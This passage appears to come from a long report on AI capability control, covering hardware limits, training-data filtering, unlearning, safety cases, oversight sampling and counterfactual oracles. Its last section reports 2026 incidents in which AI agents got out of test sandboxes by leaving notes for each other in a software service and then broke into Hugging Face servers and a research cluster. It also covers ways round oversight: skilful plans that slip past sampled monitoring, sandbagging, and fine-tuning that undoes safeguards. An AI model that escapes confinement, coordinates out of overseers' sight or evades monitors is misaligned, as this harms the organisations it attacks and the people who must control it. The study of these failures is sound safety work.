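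This part of the proposal is weak. People have all these biases and still organise coups and commit frauds, and a badly planned takeover could do a lot of harm before it failed. Confirmation bias would strengthen a system's belief that it should help people, but only if the system already held that belief. Other items on the list, such as a preference for leaving things as they are, aim to shape what the system wants rather than limit its competence.

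Trazzi and Yampolskiy also needed to stop the system from rewriting itself, and suggested forbidding this in its code or encrypting the code. They dismissed the worry that it might persuade people to make the changes, arguing that a system of human intelligence wouldn't have "social manipulation superpowers". But the people who won Yudkowsky's role-playing games by persuading their gatekeepers to let them out had only human intelligence.

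They acknowledged that the proposal has other limits. It assumes that developers will reach AGI by emulating the brain with neural networks. A ban on self-improvement might be very difficult to enforce and might conflict with making the system accept correction. No one knows whether such a heavily constrained machine could have general intelligence, and the design offers no route to a safe superintelligence. They also argued that fully specifying human limits would be as hard as building a machine that could pass for human in any conversation. Developers who wanted to match human ability exactly would therefore need something close to the technology they were trying to restrain.

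### Why a hardware limit weakens

Trazzi and Yampolskiy pointed out that evolution didn't necessarily give the brain the most efficient algorithms, so a machine restricted to fewer operations than a brain might still outperform it. Better algorithms can also weaken a hardware limit over time. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, after t years one computer can do work that would have taken gᵗ such computers at the start. If g is 3, that is 9 computers after two years and 243 after five.

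Suppose a regulator sets a limit at one thousandth of the computing power that would be dangerous with today's algorithms. How long that margin lasts depends heavily on the rate of progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain after two years | Gain after five years | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 7.6 times | 17 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 6.3 years |
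| 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times | 3 years |

Using a single rate is a simplification, because a new algorithm may help a large computer a great deal and a small one hardly at all. In that case, a strict limit would last longer than the table implies.

Better software weakens a hardware limit on a system only when the developer installs it or the system can rewrite its own code. A hardware limit therefore lasts longer as a restriction on one unchanging system than as a rule for a whole industry. A regulator could keep an industry-wide rule equally strict by lowering the limit, but if software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, that would mean cutting everyone's allowance by two-thirds annually and taking away computers that people had been using legally.

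Slow hardware also delays a result but doesn't prevent it. A machine running at a hundredth of normal speed can do a day's work in a hundred days. The delay protects people against a system that must react quickly, and gives them more time to check what it is doing. Unless they use that time, it gives little protection against a plan that can be carried out slowly.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

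Developers of language models can filter the training data, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of restricting a system's data than to his idea of restricting its hardware. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict an enormous quantity of text. If the developer removes the text on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model shouldn't learn that subject. Filtering removes one field and leaves the rest, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's idea of a system that knew only one field.

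The purpose has changed as well. Bostrom wanted to stop a machine from harming people on its own initiative, whereas most work on filtering aims to stop people from getting dangerous help from a machine. O'Brien and colleagues worked on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a public set of questions and documents that cover nearby science without being dangerous themselves, and they built the filter as follows:

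1. A language model compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched every training document for the keywords. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
3. In the two-stage version, a small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those that it scored as too risky. The stricter version skipped this step and rejected them all.
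4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the filtered text, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison.

The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strict filter, which used the keyword list alone, removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the documents in a final phase of higher-quality text. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed in the final phase to 5 per cent.

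The result was hard to measure. Each question in the public test has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They removed the questions that three other models could get right from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did little or no harm to their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

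Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, but filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of one model's documents. The filtered models scored 30.8 per cent on dangerous questions, compared with 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered ones. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because the score was 5.8 points above chance with filtering and 8.7 points above chance without it. Filtering caused no significant loss in science, general knowledge, prose or code, though the mathematics results were noisy.

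That reduction is small in absolute terms. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it hasn't learned the answer, a score of 33.7 per cent means that it has learned about 12 per cent of the answers, and 30.8 per cent means about 8 per cent. The unfiltered model had learned little dangerous information, so the experiment can't show how well the same filter would work on a model that would otherwise learn a lot.

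Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier doesn't necessarily make a better filter. Their most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspected that the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers were unlike real ones.

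Both experiments depended on finding nearly all the relevant text. In *Position*, a paper on capability control, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence the main weakness of filtering, because nobody yet has a reliable way to trace a skill back to the documents that produced it. If a training set contains 100,000 dangerous documents and a filter catches 99 per cent of them, a thousand remain. A developer who finds after training that the model has learned the subject must adjust the filter and pay for the training again.

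A broader filter removes more dangerous text but also more useful text. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need but which could also help someone make a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the damage by replacing rejected documents with others that contained the keywords but that the classifier had approved, so the model still trained on plenty of science. This works only where harmless text on related subjects can teach the useful knowledge. A general test of college biology may also miss a loss that matters only to specialists.

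A developer could avoid some of this by making two models. Most users would get the filtered one. Only scientists whose identity and work the developer had checked would get a copy trained further on the missing subject. The developer would have to keep that copy secure.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with two studies in which researchers had removed toxic and other harmful text. Some of the models trained on the filtered text were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular fact. They also suspect that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. If they are right, filtering is a method of stunting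 that can't contribute much to motivation selection.

Filtering training data is also relevant to the older worry about machines with aims of their own. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research that describes how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. The model might then be worse at such behaviour and less inclined towards it. The first effect seems more likely, since a model could have seen no published method of escaping supervision and still have a reason to escape.

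### What happens after retraining

Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, whose parameters the public can download. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on the same kind of documents they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

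The attack was small in absolute terms, using about one eighteen-hundredth as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two powerful processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting enough good text, and note that the public dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable, because someone who already has thousands of expert documents on a weapon gains less from a model trained on them. Getting the text would be much easier for a government with its own experts than for a lone amateur.

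O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models' ignorance last longer by teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors in them, and mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and the models often scored higher on the dangerous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess well.

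### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering can't help with a model that has already been trained on unfiltered data. For such models, researchers had earlier hoped to use unlearning. The developer collects a "forget set" of examples to remove and a "retain set" of examples to keep, then trains the model to do badly on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. This costs far less than training a new model.

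By the end of 2024, several groups had shown that models still held much of the knowledge they had supposedly forgotten. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppression, in which a model has a skill but doesn't show it, from removal, in which the skill is gone. Training a model to refuse is the clearest example of suppression. Unlearning was meant to remove knowledge, but the knowledge often returned after a little fine-tuning, sometimes when no one was trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers' explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a skill and leaves the skill underneath.

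Their experiments support this. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains small additions to the network so that dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside it. The two methods did about equally well in ordinary tests. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, while the same fine-tuning did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore restore a dangerous skill by accident.

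Developers can train a model against simulated attackers who try to recover the skill, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that even small changes to an attack often defeat this defence. They also see no good way yet to certify that a skill is absent. A negative test result shows only that the testers failed to bring the skill out.

In a third approach, the developer tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a known part of the network by reserving some parameters for the subject before training starts. When the model reads a document on that subject, training changes only the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which deletes most of what they held. Siddiqui and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2025 selective gradient masking among methods that change only selected parameters.

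With this approach, one training run could produce two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without. Siddiqui and colleagues say that methods that act on the network itself also often need less complete labelling than filtering does. But the dangerous knowledge has to stay in the parameters the developer assigns to it, and if the same facts are useful for ordinary science, the model may learn them in its other parameters too.

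Some researchers think that knowledge in a large model is too spread out and interconnected for anyone to remove a dangerous skill without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is very hard, but argue that making a skill difficult to recover would still stop most people who might misuse it. That is a reasonable standard for human attackers, who vary in money and patience. It is less reassuring for a very capable system trying to recover its own lost skills, because the safeguard may fail if even one such system has the resources to succeed.

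### Supplying the missing information

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write a thousand questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them in two versions. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still read and understand biology.

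Circuit breaking did better here because it interfered with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the prompt contains. If a person has already found the answer, a model that repeats it adds very little. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about web searches, which people can do without a model. But a model that searches for itself could find hundreds of papers, pick out the relevant ones and explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them, and for this its ability to read matters more than what it remembers from training.

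Filtering sensitive information out of a model's training data protects best when the model also can't look that information up. Giving a filtered model a web browser undoes part of the filtering. A developer who keeps the model on its own computers can still make the information available to trusted users, by storing it in a separate database that the model can consult only for them.

Controls that stop a model from looking up or using dangerous information are imperfect, so filtering that information out of its training data gives some protection when they fail. For open-weight models, whose users can switch off any controls around them, filtering may provide most of the protection.

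### Working out the missing information

Bostrom's inference objection is stronger than the open-book problem because it doesn't depend on anyone supplying the missing knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues give a modern version, in which a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge may be able to rebuild it from harmless facts and ordinary reasoning. The developer wouldn't want to remove either of these.

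*Deep Ignorance* provides a modest test of whether models can infer facts withheld from them. The filtered models kept most of their general biology knowledge, so if they could easily have reconstructed the missing facts, they should have beaten chance when they rated each answer separately, but they didn't. This suggests that such inference isn't automatic. However, the models were small and had no opportunity to reason before answering, so the result provides very little evidence about a far stronger model with time to think, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

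Withholding data is also likely to work better for skills that people acquired through long trial and error in laboratories than for mathematics or computer hacking, where a system can test its ideas on the computer it is already using. A good enough mathematician can derive a theorem from its axioms without reading anyone else's proof, but no one can deduce the outcome of a laboratory experiment if several outcomes are consistent with everything else they know. A strong reasoner could narrow the possibilities and design an experiment to decide between them, but someone would have to carry it out.

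### Narrow systems

A developer who builds a narrow system from the start doesn't have to remove abilities later. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of an oracle that is very skilled at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but at little else. Such a machine could be far better than any person at its subject without understanding people well enough to manipulate them.

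Systems with something like this profile already exist. Siddiqui and colleagues note that AI systems used to be specialised by design, and mention successes in weather forecasting and protein folding. A weather model can predict the motion of the atmosphere very well without being able to write a sentence. These systems are good evidence that a system stunted enough to be safe can still be useful.

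But much of what people want from an oracle is broader. Calculating how air will flow over a wing is a narrow task, whereas proving a general theorem about the equations for airflow may require ideas from distant parts of mathematics, and advising an engineer on a design requires understanding the engineer's purpose. Developers have since moved from specialised systems towards general ones, which they train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer first lists the wanted skills and then collects data only for those, but they doubt that anyone could list every wanted and unwanted skill in advance.

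### Stunting in released models

OpenAI filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the training data for an open-weight model it released, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported hints that OpenAI had done some filtering for GPT-4o, which it kept on its own computers. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies could certainly afford such work but were "incredibly secretive" about their training.

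O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering in public, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. So there is good evidence that developers have tried to stunt released models, but much less that they succeeded. A low score on dangerous questions wouldn't show that stunting worked, because a model may still have the skill but refuse to answer or deliberately underperform. The most direct check is to train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two, as both research groups did. To do that at full size, a company would have to pay for an extra training run. Outsiders can at least fine-tune a model and see how quickly the skill comes back, but only if the developer has released its weights.

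## How limits on access and limits on competence differ, and where they overlap

A system that has never caused a particular harm may lack the skill to cause it, or it may have the skill but lack the access. Its record looks the same either way. The test is whether it could cause the harm if someone gave it the missing access, such as a network connection, an account or a laboratory. If it could, only the box was preventing the harm. If it still couldn't, its limited competence would continue to protect people after the box failed.

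This access test has to be applied to each harm separately, because a model might be able to run a fraud as soon as it had an email account, yet be unable to design a weapon even in the best-equipped laboratory. The access also has to be realistic, because even a very stupid system could do almost anything with a team of experts who will do all the work. And the test covers only what a system could do. A system with both the skill and the access may still choose not to cause the harm, but then it is safe because of its motives.

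### Capabilities and environment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), argues that an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. In his terms, boxing changes the environment, stunting changes the capabilities, and neither changes the system's motives. He divides the environment into the local setting, where the developer runs the system, and the rest of the world. Better security inside a laboratory makes it harder for a system to copy itself out, while better cooperation between governments would limit the damage if it did. He also distinguishes oversight, which means noticing bad behaviour and responding to it, as prison guards do, from fixed barriers such as prison bars.

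Skill and access can substitute for each other. A system might get into a company's files because it is good at breaking into computers or because an employee gave it the password. A developer who guards against one of these still has to guard against the other.

The European Union's code of practice uses similar categories. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it calls for providers to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances, which are roughly what its setting allows it to do.

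### What each limit lets a developer claim

The distinction matters most when a developer has to argue that a system is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers might use it, and illustrates the possible arguments with a robber and a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (an inability argument), because the robber is in jail (a control argument), because the robber doesn't steal (a trustworthiness argument), or because the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond (a deference argument).

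An inability claim has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the system were running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Clymer and colleagues set out the steps for supporting one:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to make a system cause harm, lists the strategies that the system or its users could try if there were no restrictions.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easier than the real thing. For the danger that a system might support itself on the internet, one proxy is opening an account on a website that pays for small jobs.
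3. The system fails these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on human demonstrations.
4. The developer shows that fine-tuning would have brought the skill out if it was there.
5. The developer shows that the system will remain unable for as long as the permission to use it lasts.
6. The developer shows that the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users are.

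Proving that a system has a skill is easy by comparison, because a few successes are enough.

A lack-of-opportunity claim is a control argument that relies on denying the system access. Clymer and colleagues support control arguments by nearly the same steps as inability claims, except that the red team looks for ways around the restrictions, and the developer shows that the system can't carry them out. So a lack-of-opportunity claim always includes an inability claim. The developer admits that the system could cause harm if it had access, but says that it can't get around the restrictions.

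### What makes the claims lapse

Limits on competence and limits on access can both be temporary. A claim that a model lacks the opportunity to cause harm no longer holds when the setting changes, for example when an engineer adds a connection to fix a fault or a customer links the model to an email account. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore requires a safety case to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid. Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to keep the model's weights (its parameters) secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without any restrictions.

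Theft doesn't immediately make an inability claim false, because the stolen model still lacks the skill. But the claim lapses if the thief or anyone else retrains the model, finds a better way to prompt it or gives it new tools. A system that keeps learning during use may also pick up the skill without anyone intending it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that can't develop a biological weapon but works out some of the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

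Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute developed the inability argument for computer attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). In their version, the developer argues that a system can't do something "even absent any safeguards". In their main example, the developer must show that the model couldn't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in vital infrastructure. The proxy tasks for this skill are exercises that require finding a hidden string of characters. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.

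A low score means little if the evaluators didn't try hard enough to get the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues want them to refine the prompts, fine-tune the model, and add a web browser and other software until further effort brings little improvement. This addresses much of the worry about new tools, because a claim based on tests with a browser still holds when a customer supplies one. Such testing can't cover tools that nobody has invented yet, or a government's private collection of software flaws that could serve as training data. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

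Developers can allow for some of this with a margin of safety. If a model fails not only the dangerous task but also much easier versions of it, a modest improvement in prompting probably won't make it dangerous. While the developer controls the weights, it can monitor this margin and withdraw the model if the margin shrinks. It can't take back published weights, so their original margin has to cover improvements that other people make years later.

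These arguments have influenced official and company practice. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), researchers at the UK institute based an inability template and a sketch of a control case directly on the 2024 categories, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the same work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models OpenAI has released. It also covers some models used only internally, for the risk that they might get around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Further training could undermine an inability claim, and new integrations could undermine a lack-of-opportunity claim.

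Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that most of this work treats a safety case as something to assemble just before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test flights ended without a crash. They want the argument to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. The objection is a good one, especially for claims that go out of date as easily as these. Goemans and colleagues partly meet it, since their template includes a procedure for revising the case when circumstances change. But the template starts from a finished model, and by then the easiest time to leave out a skill has passed.

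Both kinds of claim also become harder to make as systems become more useful. Clymer and colleagues reason that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills, so its developer could no longer claim inability. Strict isolation would be a poor substitute, because most cognitive work involves dealing with the outside world. They expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness. The first shift has begun. OpenAI now requires its strictest security safeguards for work involving its Astra models, because it has determined that they may have a critical level of cyber capability.

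### How competence weakens a box

Access and competence are not independent, so a developer who makes a system more capable cannot assume that the box will still contain it. The probability of harm is the chance that a system tries to cause it, multiplied by the chance that it gains access if it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds once it has access. Greater competence can raise both of the last two chances.

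| System | Tries | Gains access | Succeeds | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| More competent, if the box held as well as before | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| More competent, and better at getting out | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |

If greater competence affected only the last step, the risk would be 1.8 times the original. But the skills that help a system do harm, such as planning, programming and persuasion, may also help it escape the box. In the last row, the box is unchanged but the risk is 18 times the original.

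The access test sets the chance of gaining access to 1 and keeps the other numbers the same. The original system would then have a 0.005 chance of causing harm, so its box was reducing the risk by a factor of 20. The more competent system would have a 0.009 chance, and the same box only halves its risk. A developer therefore can't measure a box once and rely on the result for later models. Conversely, removing a skill that a system would need to escape makes its existing box stronger, even if the skill has nothing to do with the final harm.

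The chance of trying may not stay fixed either. In Carlsmith's account, a system with bad motives compares its best chance of gaining power with the best it can expect from behaving well. Better odds of success make an attempt more attractive. If they doubled the chance of trying to 0.02, the risk in the last row would be 0.009, 36 times the original. But a system that could sometimes break out of its box may still not try if it strongly dislikes what happens after a failed attempt.

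Greater competence makes a system harder to monitor as well as harder to confine. Carlsmith notes that overseers may be able to check only a sample of a system's actions. If they check one in every hundred at random and recognise any harmful action they check, a clumsy plan that takes 200 harmful actions has about a 13 per cent chance of escaping notice, while a skilful plan that needs only ten has about a 90 per cent chance. Overseers may also fail to recognise harmful actions when they check them. Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is that an advanced AI could use strategies that no human would have anticipated, or that humans couldn't identify as dangerous even while watching them.

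He concludes that neither limit will be enough by itself to control a full superintelligence. A system that is much worse than people at some kinds of thinking isn't a superintelligence, so stunting can only go so far. A superintelligence's exact level of skill could still matter if somewhat weaker AIs were defending against it. Controlling the environment could work in principle, but he expects people would need help from trustworthy systems with superhuman abilities. He is more hopeful about systems near the human level, which might do a great deal of useful work, including safety work, while the available restrictions still hold.

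### Hard cases

Many real measures don't fit neatly under boxing or stunting, and some are neither. The access test settles most of them.

| Measure | Main classification | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld tool | Boxing | Someone supplies the tool |
| Withheld information | Stunting if the system can't look it up, otherwise boxing | A search engine, a helpful prompt or more training |
| Memory reset | Boxing, though it also limits competence | Notes that survive the reset |
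| Trained refusal | Motivation selection | A misleading prompt or retraining |
| Output classifier | Boxing | An output that the classifier misjudges |
| Non-agentic design | Motivation selection | Software that turns answers into actions |
| Counterfactual oracle | Motivation selection | A flaw in the way it receives rewards |

A withheld tool is the easiest case to classify. If a model could empty a bank account once it had a web browser, withholding the browser was a form of boxing. Some tools are harder to classify because they improve a system's thinking as well as extending its reach. A model that fails at a long calculation may succeed with a calculator, even though its earlier failure looked just like incompetence. But the developer can provide a calculator in a minute, so it would be unwise to count the lack of one as a limit on the system's competence.

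Limits on information are harder to classify. Leaving a fact out of a model's training limits what it knows, but the filtering experiments showed that the model can still use the fact if it appears in the prompt. For a model with a browser, then, the protection depends largely on restricting access to the information. Clymer and colleagues classify removing dangerous knowledge as control, not inability, and imagine developers repeatedly checking whether a system has relearned it. They also point out that some attacks require local facts, such as which operating system a server runs. General intelligence alone doesn't supply such facts, so keeping them secret can restrain even a very capable system, provided it can't find them out.

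A memory reset closes a channel between a system and its own later runs but doesn't change the system's skill within a single session. If the system could carry out a harmful plan once it had somewhere to keep notes, the reset was a box, and any file the system can write to and later read is a way out. If the system learns during use, however, a reset does protect an inability claim, because the developer can return the system to the version that evaluators tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which is a practical reason to value short memories and short runs.

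When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the model keeps the ability to carry them out, so it would fail an inability test. Refusal training doesn't restrict the model's access to the world either. It changes which response the model chooses, so it belongs with motivation selection, even if the model has nothing that deserves to be called a motive. Clymer and colleagues in effect agree, since they treat the risk that users will talk a model out of its good behaviour as a problem for trustworthiness arguments.

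An output classifier is a separate program that reads what a model produces and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. The user may then see the same polite message as when the model itself refuses. But the classifier restricts the model's output without changing its skills or inclinations, so it is part of a box. If the classifier is itself an AI, the developer also has to show that it will do its job honestly, so the argument that the first model is under control depends on the classifier being trustworthy.

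### Systems without goals

One reader in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion thought the division into capability control and motivation selection assumes that smart things are agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve goals. The reader suggested that a highly capable system that wasn't an agent would be another option, though it might count as capability control.

Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a design of this type. The system would explain and predict observations instead of acting on the world. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. It would have to be extremely competent to be worth building, so it is a poor example of stunting. It isn't essentially a box either, because it is meant to pursue no goals even with a network connection.

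Clymer and colleagues put the absence of goals under trustworthiness, which seems the better classification. A developer who relies on it is making a claim about the system's tendencies. This is a kind of motivation selection in which the aim is for the system to have no motives. Other people can still use the system's competence. If a predictor can accurately identify the action most likely to achieve a goal, a short program could query it for that action, carry the action out and repeat. The predictor and the program together would behave like an agent, so the safety argument would no longer hold, even though nobody had changed the predictor.

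### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle that does have goals may use its answers to pursue them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that values escape above everything else it could achieve and always has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. The paper's counterfactual oracle is meant to remain safe and useful even under these assumptions.

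People ask the oracle to predict some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer o. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads that answer. An automatic process waits to see what F turns out to be, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rule is

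R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. One such score is −(F − o)². If F has mean μ and variance σ² in a world where nobody reads the answer, the expected score in an erasure is −σ² − (μ − o)². The oracle can't change σ², so it does best by answering μ. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because when people read it the reward is already fixed at zero, and when it could affect the reward nobody reads it.

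Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the rule with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, the actual profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. An oracle trained to make accurate public predictions would have predicted 10.5, the only prediction that would match the resulting profit. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. As intended, its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were public.

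*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result in terms of incentives. The oracle has no reason to influence the actual world, because that world no longer affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant of the design in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people wouldn't have to give up any real answers.

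The method suits only questions whose answers an automatic process can check without help from anyone who has read them. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must be prepared to test the treatment when an erasure occurs. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design removes the oracle's incentive to steer people, but an honest prediction can still change events, as the public profit of 7.8 shows.

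This is motivation selection. The argument assumes that the oracle has the skill to manipulate people and a channel through which to do it, so it would fail the access test. Its reward protects people, but only if the system maximises the reward its designers specified, and a trained system might pursue something else. The automatic scoring must also be tamper-proof, which requires an ordinary box around the scoring process.

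Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, uses boxing by limiting the oracle to a list of answers that people have judged safe. But the oracle must also pursue nothing beyond the reward for its next answer. Suppose any message of up to five bits is safe, and people want a ten-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before seeing the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message, even though every answer was on the safe list.

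## What recorded breaches show about confinement

When Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the near-consensus that confinement would fail against much stronger systems, nobody had a serious escape to examine. By late 2026 there were several, and most of the well-documented ones happened while developers were testing how good their models were at hacking.

In such a test, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools) must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated network. Developers want to measure the most the model can do, so they usually switch off the filters that would block hacking in a released product. They are then instructing a model with strong hacking skills to hack, and relying mainly on the box to keep it away from real computers.

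### The incidents compared

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got out of closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that attacked real organisations through an internet connection the operators didn't know about.

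| Incident | Intended boundary | Was it closed? | Who opened it | What the system reached | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to early July | No internet for many tasks, and no contact between separate agents | Yes, apart from an internal service that supplied software | The agents | The internet, and administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
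| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | The same | Yes, with the same exception | The agents | 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code collections and some internal data | OpenAI stopped the tests, shut the main model down and locked up its weights |
| OpenAI's own systems, to 19 July | Agents confined to their sandboxes | Yes, with the same exception | The agents | Administrator control of a research cluster | OpenAI rebuilt the cluster and removed the software service |
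| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A simulated network with no internet | No | The operators, by mistake | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and contacted the company |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | No | The operators, by mistake | 15 real systems, and further systems at a security company | The same |
| Anthropic, internal research model | The same | No | The operators, by mistake | One company's application | The model stopped when it recognised a real target; Anthropic then responded as above |

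In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that weren't public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions the case but doesn't describe the boundary around the agent, so we can count it as a breach but can't tell whether a closed box failed.

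### A box that the agents opened

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many tasks allowed no internet access, and agents working on different tasks had no permitted way to communicate. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal service that had a limited internet connection.

The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed files available only online. It tried to reach them through the software service and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some of these agents had reached the internet.

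An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed signs as the main news in OpenAI's report. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

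OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It made the connection because of an alert about its own systems, where agents had meanwhile taken control of a research cluster.

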